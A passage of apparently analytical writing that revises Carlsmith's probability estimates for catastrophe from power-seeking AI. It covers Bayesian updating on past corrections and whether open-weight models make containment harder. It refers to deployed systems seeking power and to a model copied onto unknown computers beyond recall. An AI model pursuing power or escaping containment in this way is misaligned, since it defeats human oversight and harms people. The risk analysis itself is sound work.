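The successful corrections are a reason to doubt the fifth premise only if they were more likely to happen in a world where it is false. Carlsmith expected easy corrections to come first in either case. Suppose, for illustration, that a record like the present one had a 95% chance of arising if the premise is false and an 80% chance if it is true. Carlsmith's 40% should then fall to

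(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 36%,

and the total for all six premises from about 5.1% to 4.6%. To cut the 40% in half, the record would have to be about 2.7 times as likely in a world where the premise is false. This is hard to defend if most of the cases were ones that people would have corrected anyway.

Someone who lowered the figure to 20% because of these cases should therefore raise it most of the way back to 40%. They would need a further reason to go above 40%.

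Open weights let more people run a model. Carlsmith argues that as more people become able to run dangerous systems, at least one of them is more likely to be careless, overconfident or willing to gamble. This most directly supports the fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage. It supports the fifth premise only if the damage then spreads beyond what people can contain. Open weights make containment harder because they can't be recalled. They may also make it easier, because more defenders have capable models and a single system is less likely to be far ahead of all the others.

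Carlsmith's 40% estimate already allows for systems that nobody can withdraw, since the original analysis included the example of a model copied onto unknown computers. The estimate should rise only in response to developments that have turned out worse than Carlsmith expected. The short lag between the best closed models and open ones such as Kimi K3 may be one such development.
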